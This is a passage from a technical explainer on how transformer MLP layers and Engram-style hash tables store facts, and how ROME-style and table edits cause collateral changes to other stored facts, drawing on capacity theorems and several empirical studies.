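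A trained layer can avoid much of this because training does not have to store facts by plain addition. In the weighted sum that Garcia and colleagues derive for an MLP layer, the weight of example i in the lookup of example j is proportional to

kᵢᵀ C⁻¹ kⱼ

rather than to kᵢ · kⱼ. Here C is the average of kkᵀ over the stored examples, and the result requires C to be invertible. Multiplying by C⁻¹, a step known as whitening, shrinks the directions that many keys share, such as the common positive part that a ReLU leaves behind. If a layer stored exactly as many facts as its keys have entries, and no key were a combination of the others, whitening would remove the cross-talk completely. With more facts than that, some cross-talk has to remain. ROME applies a similar correction to its edits, which is why the whitened overlap, and not the plain cosine, measures their side effects.

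A transformer adds up the outputs of its layers, so it also lacks the protection against heavy items that a Count Sketch gets from taking the median.

But the transformer has an advantage after the lookup. A sketch must return a number, and any cross-talk makes that number wrong. A language model only has to give the right answer a higher score than every other answer. For a fact i with value vᵢ and a wrong answer with value u, the margin in a linear associative memory is

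(vᵢ − u) · vᵢ + Σ [(vᵢ − u) · vₜ] (kₜ · kᵢ)

where the sum runs over all other facts t. The first term is the signal. Another fact can only reduce the margin if its key overlaps with the one in the lookup and its value distinguishes between the two answers. In the table above, the edit removed the Colosseum's cross-talk towards Madrid and replaced it with equal cross-talk towards Paris. Its margin stayed at 0.2.

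Choosing among answers also changes what a false positive means. A Bloom filter returns "no" for most items it never stored, but a layer that always picks the highest-scoring answer returns one for any key. Defining a false-positive rate for such a layer requires a score threshold or an "I don't know" answer.

### How many facts fit

One can read back far more items from a plain sum by choosing among candidate answers. In the earlier case of a million items with random keys of length d = 16,384, the noise is 7.8 times as large as the signal. If each item is a fact whose value is a random vector of length 1, more than 98 per cent of the output's squared length is noise. But if the values have D = 4,096 entries, the noise points in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, and only about 1/√D, or 1/64, of its length lies along any one answer's vector. The noise in a typical score is therefore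 7.8/64, or 0.12. The right answer will score about 1, and the best of a million wrong answers about 0.6.

The noise in a score is about √(n/(dD)) for n facts, so the number of facts that fit grows with d × D, the number of weights in W₂. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves a result of this kind. A linear memory with d² weights can store close to d² facts, and an MLP can store a number of facts nearly proportional to its number of weights. Both results hold up to powers of the logarithm of the number of facts. In the paper's experiments, the longest list that each kind of memory could be trained to recall with 99 per cent accuracy grew as the theorems predict. If the keys of the linear memory are exactly orthogonal, it stores only d facts. Storing more requires keys that overlap, which makes collateral damage possible.

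The theorems assume that inputs and values are random directions, spread evenly over a sphere. The theorem for linear memories also assumes that no two facts have the same answer. Nichani and colleagues note that without this condition the capacity can fall to as little as d. This happens because facts with the same answer all contribute cross-talk in the same direction. If p of the stored facts have the answer Paris, the noise in the score for Paris is about √(p/d). For p = 1,640 this is 0.32, more than twice the noise from a million facts with different answers. Common answers should therefore be the most frequent wrong answers.

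Later work relaxed the assumptions about the vectors. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues) reports that the earlier constructions fail on unevenly spread vectors like those inside language models. The same researchers' method, set out in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), accepts almost any set of distinct input vectors. (These papers use "key" for the vector that enters the whole layer, not for the activations that enter W₂.) An encoder maps each input exactly to a short code, and a random matrix expands the code into an output. The output only has to rank the stored value first, not equal it.

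The number of weights an MLP needs to store a set of facts depends on how easy the values are to tell apart. To favour value vᵢ over vⱼ, an output must have a positive cosine with the difference vᵢ − vⱼ. Dugan and colleagues define the decodability ρ of a set of values as the smallest of these cosines over all pairs, under the best possible choice of outputs. The number of weights in their construction is proportional to 1/ρ². In their experiments, ρ predicted the size of MLP needed for a fixed number of facts with an R² above 0.97, both for constructed MLPs and for ones trained by gradient descent. The largest overlap between any two values was a much worse predictor, with an R² of about 0.44 for constructed MLPs and 0.10 for trained ones.

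For example, if there are only two values and they are 18 degrees apart, their cosine is high, at 0.95, but an output that points along the difference between them still separates them perfectly, and ρ is 1. The finding concerns values, not keys, but it suggests that the worst pair can be a poor measure of a memory.

Garcia and colleagues reached a similar capacity in 2026 with a simpler construction. The layer multiplies two random projections of the input entry by entry to make a key, and W₂ is the plain sum of outer products. The overlap of two keys is then roughly the square of the overlap of their inputs. Inputs 72 degrees apart produce keys that overlap by about 0.10 rather than 0.31, while inputs 18 degrees apart still produce an overlap of 0.90. The layer is thus more selective than a linear memory, though much less so than a hash table. For evenly spread vectors, the smallest margin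 over all n facts is at least

1 − c √(n log n / (dD))

where c is a constant that the theorem leaves open. This matches the rough calculation above, with the logarithm accounting for the worst case among many facts and answers.

For other vectors, the cross-talk term is multiplied by three factors. The first two measure how crowded the keys and the values are compared with random ones. The third is large when facts with overlapping keys also have easily confused answers, as with two physicists who have similar keys and work in different but related fields. The number of weights needed grows with the square of the product of these factors, so doubling the crowding of the keys quadruples it. In tests on artificial vectors with varying crowding, the formula tracked the measured margins with an R² of at least 0.95.

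| Construction | Assumption about inputs | Assumption about values | Weights needed for n facts, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues, MLP | Random, evenly spread | Random, evenly spread | n log¹² n |
| Dugan and colleagues | Almost any | Decodability ρ above 0 | n log n / ρ² |
| Garcia and colleagues | Any, at a cost for crowding | Any, at a cost for crowding | n log n × (crowding factors)² |

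Any memory needs at least about n log₂ n bits to store n facts when each fact has about n possible answers. The proof is a counting argument like the one for Bloom filters. If each fact has M possible answers, there are Mⁿ possible lists of answers, and telling them apart takes n log₂ M bits. For a million facts with a million possible answers each, that is about 20 bits per fact.

It is unclear how far these results apply to real models. Networks trained by gradient descent need six to ten times fewer weights than the best construction of Garcia and colleagues, so they must arrange their facts in a way that the construction does not capture. The experiments with transformers used a single layer. To make that layer rely on its MLP, Dugan and colleagues removed the connections that let information bypass the MLP and froze parts of the attention mechanism. Nichani and colleagues prove that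 a one-layer transformer can store its facts in the attention weights instead.

Two of the experiments bear on collateral damage. In a transformer, attention passes the MLP a slightly wrong input. Garcia and colleagues found that an MLP could hold every fact correctly and still perform poorly there until its margins were well above zero. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* puts the tolerable input error at about √(D/(n log n)), where n is the number of facts. Quadrupling n cuts this tolerance to slightly less than half, so a fuller layer is easier to disturb.

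In the other experiment, Garcia and colleagues compared two ways of changing 10 per cent of the facts in a one-layer model of books and their authors. When they replaced the whole MLP with a new one trained on the revised list, the model scored 0.999 on a measure that combines successful edits, transfer to rephrased prompts and preservation of other facts. The best existing method for editing weights in place scored 0.550. The damage came from changing the weights without refitting the other facts, not from lack of space, since the revised facts did fit into an MLP. In this respect the MLP resembles a perfect hash function, which also has to be recomputed when its set of keys changes.

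### Overlaps measured in language models

The calculation for a million facts assumed random keys. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) offers some evidence on how real models arrange their vectors. Liu and colleagues studied models from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They computed the cosine between every pair of rows in each model's output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The mean squared cosine fell roughly in proportion to 1/D, where D is the number of entries in each row, as it would for random vectors.

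This evidence is indirect because the rows represent tokens at the model's output, not subjects inside an MLP layer. Overlaps several times larger than random could also shrink as 1/D, so the trend doesn't determine the constant.

There is a mathematical reason why the average cannot be much smaller than random. Liu and colleagues cite a bound by Lloyd Welch, according to which the largest overlap among n vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, with n greater than d, is at least

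√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

The proof averages over all pairs, so the square of this expression is also a lower limit for the mean squared overlap. For a million keys and d = 16,384, the limit is only 1.6 per cent below 1/d, the average for random keys. Training therefore has little room to reduce the average overlap between keys, but it can change which facts overlap.

In toy networks with 1,000 features of unequal frequency, Liu and colleagues found that frequent features came close to the most even arrangement possible, while rare features overlapped more. If facts behave the same way, edits should do the most damage to facts that rarely appear in the training data.

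Even a measured average can hide a cluster of close neighbours. Suppose 20 of a million other facts have keys within 18 degrees of the edited key, and the rest have random keys. Each of the 20 receives at least 95 per cent of the edit, but together they raise the mean squared overlap with the edited key by only about 30 per cent.

### Five predictions

None of the capacity papers predicts collateral damage in a pretrained language model. The following predictions combine those papers' formulas with the formulas for sketches. They apply to an edit of W₂ in one layer with keys of length d. The size of an edit is the length of the change it makes to the edited fact's value.

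1. The mean squared interference on an unrelated fact is about 1/d of the squared size of the edit. With d = 16,384, the value of an unrelated fact typically shifts by 1/128 of the edit's size. In the example with a million facts, the right answer led by about 0.4, so a single edit of ordinary size should almost never change an unrelated answer. Frequent errors on unrelated facts after one edit would mean that the edit is very large, that the keys are far from random, or that the damage arises in some other way.

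2. Independent interference from n edits adds up as √n. If each edit replaces one random value of length 1 with another, the total shift in an unrelated value reaches length 1 after about 8,200 edits. Growth in proportion to n would point to errors that share a direction, for example because the keys have a common positive part and many edits write the same answer.

3. Under random hashing, the damaged facts have no connection in meaning with the edited one. Under similarity-preserving hashing, damage is greatest for the most similar facts and falls with distance, down to the random level of about 1/d. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to test close neighbours separately, and measure distance between keys as well as between topics.

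4. An edit does not reach a logical consequence unless the keys overlap. After the edit to Jack Depp's father, a question about Lily-Rose Depp's brothers uses the key for Lily-Rose Depp. If this key is orthogonal to Jack's, her value stays the same. If the keys do overlap, her value receives a share of the change written for Jack, which is a new father and not a new brother. Overlap alone therefore gives no reason to expect the right consequence.

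5. With the editing method fixed, damage depends on how the model arranges its keys. Two models with layers of the same size should suffer different amounts of damage from the same edits if one has more crowded keys. Within one model, the facts in crowded regions should be the most vulnerable. If damage varied with the method but not with the overlaps between keys, that would count against every version of the hashing account.

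## Tests of whether language models hash their facts

An edit puts different facts at risk depending on whether a model scatters its keys at random or gives similar facts similar keys. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind took the closest look at this in an ordinary language model, studying how the open model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays.

### Scrambled names

The team chose 1,500 athletes because a name alone usually gives little clue to the sport, so the model has to memorise most of the answers. They disabled parts of the model and narrowed the lookup down to MLP layers 2 to 6, which have about 50,000 neurons in total. These layers alone identified the sport (baseball, basketball or American football) for 86 per cent of the two-token names in a filtered list.

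The input to these layers is roughly the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname, which makes facts awkward to look up. The vectors for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, both basketball players, have the same sum as those for the made-up names Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. So if a neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, and that sum exceeds its threshold for both players, it must also exceed the threshold for at least one of the made-up names.

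The hash-and-lookup hypothesis is a possible way around this problem. Under this hypothesis, early layers scramble each name into a code that is nearly orthogonal to the code of every other name, even one with the same first name or surname. Later layers look up the code and return the sport. In the pure form of the hypothesis, the scrambling would be random hashing, independent of the training data. The codes would therefore carry no information about the sport, and the early layers would treat the names of athletes and of unknown people alike.

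The team also found evidence against a simpler account, in which each neuron responds directly to several full names and the outputs of many neurons add up to the right answer. If that were so, the five layers would work in parallel, and the same neurons would matter for everything the model recalls about an athlete. Cutting the connections between the layers made the model's predictions clearly worse. When the team removed neurons one at a time and tracked nine facts about Michael Jordan, a neuron's effect on one fact barely predicted its effect on another. Facts about the same person can therefore depend on largely different neurons.

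Hash-and-lookup did better, though not in its pure form. The team trained a linear classifier to read the sport from the hidden vectors after each layer, and tested it on athletes it had not seen. Under pure hashing, accuracy should stay at chance in the early layers and then jump suddenly. Instead, the classifier reached about 50 per cent on the summed name vectors, where chance is 33 per cent, and improved fairly smoothly from there. Accuracy rose more sharply between layers 4 and 5, partly because of a single neuron in layer 5 that responds mainly to baseball players. The MLP layers also produced larger outputs for real athletes than for unknown combinations of the same first names and surnames, which pure hashing rules out.

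The early layers do scramble names to some extent. To measure this, the team averaged a layer's outputs for two athletes, swapped the surnames, and recorded how far the average moved. The result is 0 per cent for a layer that adds the separate effects of first name and surname, and 100 per cent if the swapped names are no closer to the originals than any other unknown names. Most of the MLP layers scored 60 to 70 per cent. With randomly shuffled weights the figure was only 20 to 40 per cent, so the scrambling is learned and not just a by-product of the nonlinearity. The hidden vector, to which each layer only adds its output, was about 30 per cent scrambled after layer 2 and 50 per cent after layer 6.

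The team concluded that hash-and-lookup "seems false in the strong form" but may be partly true, and warned that the partial version is very hard to refute. In one experiment, they removed the part of each athlete's vector that lay in the space spanned by the other athletes' vectors. The baseball neuron could still pick out baseball players slightly better than chance, which looked like evidence of a separate code for each athlete. They later realised that a noisy "plays baseball" direction could survive the same procedure.

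If these layers are typical, keys fall somewhere between the two versions of hashing. Half the additive structure remains after layer 6, so Michael Jordan's vector probably overlaps with those of other Michaels. The vectors of two basketball players probably overlap a little more than those of a random pair, since a linear classifier can read the sport from them. In a companion post, Google DeepMind describes many lookup tasks as memorisation helped by rules of thumb, and suggests that a name's cultural origin may hint at the sport. Such hints give similar keys an advantage in training, because what the model learns about one athlete then helps with another. The study covers one model and one relation with three possible answers, and it does not directly measure damage because the team did not edit any facts.

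### Confident errors under limited memory

Hallucination, in which a language model confidently states something false, is the counterpart of a Bloom filter's false positive. Guo and Li analyse hallucination for facts that follow no pattern, such as phone numbers. They imagine a very large universe of plausible statements, of which n are facts. In a task called membership testing, a model stores the facts during training and then has to score any statement between 0 and 1, estimating the probability that the statement is a fact.

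Let μ_K be the distribution of scores over facts and μ_N the distribution over non-facts. If facts are a tiny share of the universe, the minimum memory is

n · KL(μ_K‖μ_N) bits

apart from a term that becomes negligible per fact as n grows. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log₂(μ_K(x)/μ_N(x)) over the scores x that facts receive. It is large when non-facts rarely get the scores that facts get. In a Bloom filter every stored item scores 1 and a share ε of the others also scores 1, so the divergence is log₂(1/ε), the familiar 6.6 bits per item at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

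Guo and Li prove that, for a given amount of memory, a language model does best by giving every fact the same high score, giving that score to a share q of the non-facts, and giving 0 to the rest. They measure performance with the standard logarithmic loss, which is −ln x for a fact with score x and −ln(1 − x) for a non-fact. The memory needed is log₂(1/q) bits per fact, which depends only on the share of non-facts that get the same score as the facts. The model could give other non-facts intermediate scores, but this would add to the loss and save no memory. Forgetting a fact completely is even worse, because a fact with score 0 has infinite loss.

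With b bits per fact, the share of non-facts that get full confidence is 2^(−b). Suppose a model stores 10,000 identity numbers of 13 digits, using 10 bits for each. About one in 1,024 of the 10 trillion possible numbers then gets the same score as a stored one, which makes nearly 10 billion false positives. Raising the threshold for a yes can't remove them without also rejecting the stored numbers.

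A model that only has to answer yes or no can save a little memory by forgetting some facts. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, forgetting a tenth of the facts reduces the memory needed from 6.6 to 5.5 bits per fact. If the set of possible statements is unlimited, a model with finite memory cannot eliminate false positives unless it rejects everything.

Guo and Li tested the theory by training two-layer transformers from scratch to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. In a model with one parameter per string, most non-facts scored near 0, but a visible minority scored as high as the facts. The measured divergence was about 12 per cent above the theoretical minimum for the same losses. When training put more weight on recalling facts, false positives also increased.

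They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model, on 10,000 items, either random 13-digit numbers or the ISBNs of real books. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. Real ISBNs share publisher prefixes, so the false ones had to follow the same prefix statistics. Across twelve runs, the divergence was 14 to 22 per cent above the minimum, with no visible difference between random numbers and ISBNs. The additional matrices held only about 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trained parameter, compared with about 2 in the small transformers. Estimating a model's memory for facts from its number of weights may therefore lead to predicting far too few false positives.

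These results concern hallucination under limited memory, not the effects of editing. The theorem describes a fixed set of facts and gives no rule for changing one of them. It treats all non-facts as interchangeable, so it does not predict which ones a model will wrongly accept. A good fit to the bound also does not show that a model hashes its facts, because the bound applies to every kind of memory.

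The formula gives a baseline for adding facts. If a model has to store twice as many facts in the same memory, b halves, and even a perfectly efficient memory's false positive rate rises from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. Replacing one fact with another leaves n unchanged, so any extra false positives after such an edit would have to come from how the editor changed the weights.

### Models with built-in hash tables

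Some recent language models contain hash tables. DeepSeek described its version, Engram, in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026). At each position, an Engram module looks up the last two or three tokens, called an n-gram, in tables of learned vectors. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion pairs, too many for each to have its own row. The module therefore uses several hash functions, each with its own smaller table, and joins the retrieved vectors end to end. It multiplies the result by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that is high when the retrieved vector fits the current hidden vector. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram layers in two of its blocks.

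This hashing is random with respect to meaning, so two n-grams that share a row usually have nothing else in common. Two features protect against such collisions. N-grams that collide in one table will rarely collide in the others, and the gate should suppress a vector that doesn't fit the context.

In *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory*, Lin (2026) tested the effect of removing collisions among common phrases. Lin used a perfect hash function to give each of the 100,000 most frequent 2-grams and the 100,000 most frequent 3-grams its own row, and left the rest in hashed tables. The frequent 2-grams accounted for about 55 per cent of 2-gram lookups, and the frequent 3-grams for 23 per cent of 3-gram lookups. The comparison model hashed everything and had the same number of parameters, about 314 million. Lin trained each version three times on roughly 82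 million tokens.

The average validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts new text, was 4.480 without these collisions and 4.481 with them. The difference is about a tenth of the variation between runs. Other table sizes gave no consistent advantage either, but this evidence is weaker because Lin reports no spread for those runs and lists the same parameter count for tables of 300,000 and 800,000 rows, which cannot be right if the rest of the model is the same.

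The effect may be small partly because frequent n-grams did not often collide with each other in the comparison model, which had two tables of 500,000 rows for each n-gram length. If the hashing is random, a frequent n-gram has about an 18 per cent chance of sharing its row with another frequent one in a given table, and a 3 per cent chance of doing so in both. Collisions with rare n-grams are much more common, but rare n-grams seldom change a shared row during training.

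Lin suggests that collisions may help by making it harder for the model to overfit common phrases. Early in training, all versions predicted text after frequent n-grams better than text after rare ones, but later the order reversed. The reversal came after 2,000 to 2,750 steps in versions with private rows and after 3,000 steps in those without. The earlier reversal with private rows fits Lin's explanation but doesn't prove it. Lin also notes that the effect could disappear with more training data.

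Other developers have found collisions harmful. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026), which introduced the LongCat-Flash-Lite model, reports that collisions slow learning and make the model worse, and that they were unusually frequent when the table size was close to a whole multiple of the vocabulary size. This can happen with a simple hash function that numbers the V tokens from 0, gives the pair (a, b) the number aV + b, and takes the remainder after dividing by the number of rows. If the table has exactly 30V rows, the result depends only on b and on the remainder of a divided by 30. A common second token such as "the" then has just 30 rows for all the tokens that can come before it, while the rows for rare second tokens stay almost empty.

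*TF-Engram* (2026) proposes giving phrases their own entries on disk, arguing that a shared row can mislead the model. *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026), however, suggests that the gate makes collisions matter less.

Some models hardly use their tables. *Think Twice* (2026) reports that the gate in the Metis-1.6 models never rose above 0.0141 after training. Removing the memory did almost no harm, and the larger model became very slightly better. A nearly closed gate hides any harm from collisions as well as any benefit from the memory.

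These results don't show that an edit to a shared row is harmless. In Lin's experiment, the collisions were present from the first training step, so the rest of the network could adapt to them. An edit changes a row after training, and the rest of the network doesn't adjust. Validation loss is also averaged over all text, so it would barely change if an edit ruined the model's predictions for a few hundred phrases.

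### Editing facts in hashed tables

Two studies from 2026 edited such tables directly. In *User as Engram*, Li (2026) trained small Engram models (up to 1.2 billion parameters) and wrote facts about invented users into their tables, such as the name of a user's doctor. The last words of the prompt select about 16 rows, and a short optimisation finds values for those rows that produce the right answer.

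Li then measured the loss on 262,000 tokens of unrelated text. For 20 users, editing the table raised the loss by an average of 0.00005 bits per byte. LoRA training on the same facts raised it by an average of 1.784, more than tripling the original loss. LoRA changes weights that every input uses, and Li trained it for 1,500 steps per fact, so the comparison is weak evidence about editors such as ROME, which are designed to avoid affecting other keys.

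The tiny increase is consistent with random hashing. If each table has 50,000 rows, as Li's description suggests, the model reads one of a fact's 16 rows at a given position in unrelated text with probability 16/50,000. This would happen at about 84 positions per fact in the whole test text. At nearly all of them, only one of the 16 retrieved vectors would change, and the gate might stay almost closed anyway.

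Facts about the same user interfered with each other much more. With 1,000 of them in the table at once, a model with 339 million parameters ranked the right first token top only 35 per cent of the time, compared with at least 98 per cent when each fact had its own rows. Li attributes the loss to interference while the facts are optimised together, not to the size of the table. Two facts with the same trigger words have the same address, so the later one overwrites the earlier.

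In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) edited a far larger model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in n-gram tables. They made 2,000 edits from CounterFact, a benchmark that replaces true facts with false ones. One edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, and the benchmark then checks that the model still gives French a higher probability than English for Montesquieu. Their method stores each change under the exact n-gram instead of in the hashed row, so hash collisions cannot spread it to other n-grams.

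The edits still caused some damage. Before them, the model had answered 17,534 neighbouring prompts correctly; afterwards, it got 567 of these wrong. Of those 567 prompts, 92 per cent contained at least one edited n-gram, usually one that belonged to a different edit. The published figures imply that the model got about 30 per cent of the prompts with an edited n-gram wrong, compared with 0.28 per cent of the rest. Cai and colleagues think that small numerical differences between runs may explain the errors on prompts without an edited n-gram.

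Here facts collide because they share wording. Two people whose names end in the same tokens can use the same entry even if they have nothing else in common, so the table preserves similarity of wording but not of meaning.

Shorter n-grams occur in more sentences, so the length of the edited n-grams shows how much sharing matters. Before any edits, the model preferred the original answer on 86.8 per cent of neighbouring prompts.

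| Lengths of edited n-grams | Successful edits (%) | Neighbouring prompts with the original answer preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68.9 | 87.4 |
| 3 | 90.3 | 86.6 |
| 2 | 98.3 | 84.5 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 99.5 | 85.2 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 99.0 | 74.6 |

Editing only 4-grams did no visible damage, but almost a third of the edits failed. The last two rows are easier to compare because nearly all edits succeeded in both. Adding single tokens, which appear in many unrelated sentences, increased the damage by more than ten percentage points.

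Shared n-grams also explain most of the failed edits. After 5,000 edits, only 433 facts shared an edited n-gram with another fact, but they accounted for 48 of the 49 failures. Their failure rate was 11 per cent, compared with 0.02 per cent for the rest.

Cai and colleagues also prove a bound on the damage. Suppose an edit changes entry j by the vector uⱼ, and unrelated text uses that entry with probability pⱼ. If the model adds up the entries it retrieves, the average squared change in the memory's output on unrelated text is at most

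s Σ pⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

where s is the largest number of edited entries that a single position can use. If every pⱼ equals 1/w, this has the same form as the average error in a sketch with w cells per row. The bound covers the memory's output and not the model's final answer. Their method uses the idea by penalising large changes to short or frequent n-grams, but this made little difference in practice. Without the penalty, the model still preferred the original answer on 84.7 per cent of neighbouring prompts, compared with 85.2 per cent with it.

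One of the baselines edited the hashed rows themselves, and its figure was only 66.6 per cent. Hash collisions may be part of the reason, but this baseline also changed entries for every token in the prompt, while EngramEdit changed only those at the end of the subject's name. A test to isolate the effect of collisions would have to make the same edits at the same positions, once in hashed rows and once in private ones. No published study appears to have done this.

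Unlike all these tables, an ordinary MLP layer learns its addresses. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) describes edits to a memory that is closer to an MLP layer because its addresses depend on the model's hidden state. Changing a single row replaced the target fact every time. Random unrelated facts hardly changed, but facts stored in the same part of the memory did. As similarity-preserving hashing predicts, this leakage increased with the cosine similarity between their hidden vectors and that of the edited fact, from about 5 per cent for cosines below 0.2 to 21 per cent between 0.2 and 0.4 and 50 per cent between 0.4 and 0.6.

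## How one ROME-style edit changes other facts

An ordinary MLP layer has no rows that belong to a single phrase or person, so an editor has to change a matrix that every fact in the layer uses. ROME computes the edit with a formula that also gives the exact change to every other value the matrix returns.

### The steps of an edit

Suppose we want a model to place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. ROME starts from a fixed layer that does not depend on the fact being edited. For GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues chose layer 18 of 48, based on average results from their causal tracing experiment. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, the default is layer 6.

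ROME next computes the key by running the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and recording the vector that enters W₂ at the last token. The words before the name affect this vector slightly, so ROME averages it over about 20 texts. Without the random texts, the overall score in the paper's tests fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

ROME then uses gradient descent, with the model's weights fixed, to find a new value. This is a vector v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. Since the same key retrieves everything the layer holds about the Space Needle, a second term in the loss penalises changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a". This protection is imperfect. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

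Finally, ROME changes W₂, written W from here on, so that it returns v* for the key k. Many matrices would do this, and ROME picks the one with the smallest total squared error on the facts already stored. Let K be the matrix whose columns are the stored keys, V the matrix of their values, and C = KKᵀ. If W is already the best fit to the stored facts, then WC = VKᵀ. The new matrix Ŵ must also satisfy Ŵk = v*, and a Lagrange multiplier Λ for this condition gives ŴC = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves

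Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The change is called "rank-one" because it is the outer product of two vectors. Multiplying C by a constant does not affect the result, so C can also be the average of kkᵀ over the stored keys.

### How much of the edit reaches another fact

To find the effect of editing fact i on fact j, multiply the change in W by the key of fact j:

(Ŵ − W)kⱼ = p(i,j) (v* − Wkᵢ), with p(i,j) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ

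The edit's residual, v* − Wkᵢ, is the difference between the new value and the old one. Editing fact i changes the value of fact j by p(i,j) times the residual, where p(i,j) is the whitened overlap, a coefficient Hu and colleagues derived. It is 1 for the edited fact, and a fact with p = 0.1 changes by a tenth of the residual. Every affected value moves along the same line, so an edit from Seattle to Paris moves other values towards Paris if p is positive and away from it if p is negative.

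The earlier example gave the Eiffel Tower the key (1, 0), the Colosseum (0, 1) and the Prado (0.6, 0.8). With plain addition, an edit to the Colosseum also adds 0.8 of the edit to the Prado and leaves the Eiffel Tower unchanged. With the whitening in the ROME update, the Prado receives 0.59 of the edit and the Eiffel Tower receives −0.35. This lowers the total squared damage but spreads some of it to the Eiffel Tower. The ROME coefficient is also asymmetric, since an edit to the Prado adds 0.8 of the edit to the Colosseum, compared with 0.59 in the other direction.

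A short calculation that goes beyond Hu and colleagues' paper gives the average damage. Take C as the average of kkᵀ, square p(i,j), and average over all keys j:

mean of p² = kᵢᵀC⁻¹ C C⁻¹kᵢ / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ)² = 1 / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ)

For the three landmarks, kᵀC⁻¹k is 2.46, 2.04 and 1.5. Their mean is 2, the number of entries in each key, because the average of kᵀC⁻¹k over all keys is the trace of C⁻¹C, which equals the dimension d. A typical edit therefore has a mean squared overlap of about 1/d, the same as for random vectors.

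But here whitening keeps the average squared overlap near 1/d whether the keys are spread evenly or clustered, so the result does not require random keys. Average damage of this size would therefore fit both random and similarity-preserving hashing. The arrangement of the keys determines only how the damage is distributed among facts. With a million keys and d = 16,384, the squared overlaps for a typical edit add up to about 61. Each of the million facts could receive 0.8 per cent of the edit, or 61 facts could each receive the full edit and the others nothing. At most 244 facts could receive half of the edit or more.

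Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 tokens of all kinds in Wikipedia text, not only from the names of subjects, so the average of 1/d applies to running text. If the last tokens of names share directions that are rare in other text, whitening magnifies those directions, and names overlap with each other more than that average. An edit could then leave most text almost unchanged and still disturb many other names.

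### Overlaps in eleven models

Hu and colleagues measured the coefficient p in eleven models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 13B. They took 128 facts from CounterFact that all the models completed correctly, recorded the key at each subject's last token, and computed p for every pair of facts in every layer. In all the models, most values of p were close to zero, with a heavy tail of much larger ones. The peak at zero was sharper in larger models.

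They conclude that models tend toward storing facts at right angles and get closer to this as they grow. The peak is weaker evidence for that than it seems, because whitening would produce small average overlaps for almost any set of keys. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, the angles between keys clustered around 90 degrees after whitening but not before.

The largest overlaps are more informative. Hu and colleagues list the top 20 in the first layer of four models. In GPT-J, seven pairs have p = 1.00 (14 matrix entries, since each pair is counted in both directions), and the next largest value is 0.13. One pair is the University of Washington, which appears twice in the sample. Another is the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and a third is Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. Hu and colleagues think such pairs collide because the facts are closely related.

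A simpler explanation is that the names in each pair end alike. All seven pairs share their last word or last few letters, including "ovsky" for the two Vladimirs and ".1" for the two operating systems, so they very probably share their last token. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP layer in parallel, as Meng and colleagues note, so its first MLP layer receives only the vector for the current token. In most transformers, attention would already have mixed in the earlier tokens. GPT-J also adds information about word order only inside attention, so two names with the same last token must have the same key in that first layer, and p must be exactly 1 in both directions.

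Other pairs in the lists support this explanation. The table shows the share of an edit to the first subject that would reach the second in each model's first layer. Where a pair is missing from the published list, the table gives the smallest listed value as an upper limit.

| Edited subject → other subject | Same ending? | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Mayakovsky → Vladimir Bukovsky | Yes | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
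| Mac OS X 10.1 → Windows 8.1 | Yes | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Ilya Nikolaevich Ulyanov → Nikolay Nekrasov | Yes | 0.74 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Internet Explorer 5 → Microsoft Internet Explorer 6 | No | 0.71 | 0.50 | at most 0.07 |
| Windows 2000 → Windows Server 2012 | No | 0.71 | at most 0.35 | at most 0.07 |

In GPT-J, two versions of the same browser have keys that hardly overlap, while products of rival companies have identical keys if their names end the same way. The GPT-2 models apply attention before the MLP and add position information to each token, so names with the same ending get similar but not identical keys.

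The first layer of GPT-J thus works like a hash table with one cell for each token in the vocabulary. Names that end in the same token share a cell, so they collide exactly. These collisions depend on spelling rather than meaning, as in the n-gram tables of Engram. Hu and colleagues write that an edit to this layer that makes French Mayakovsky's native language would also make it Bukovsky's. The edit should also affect every other name that ends in the same token.

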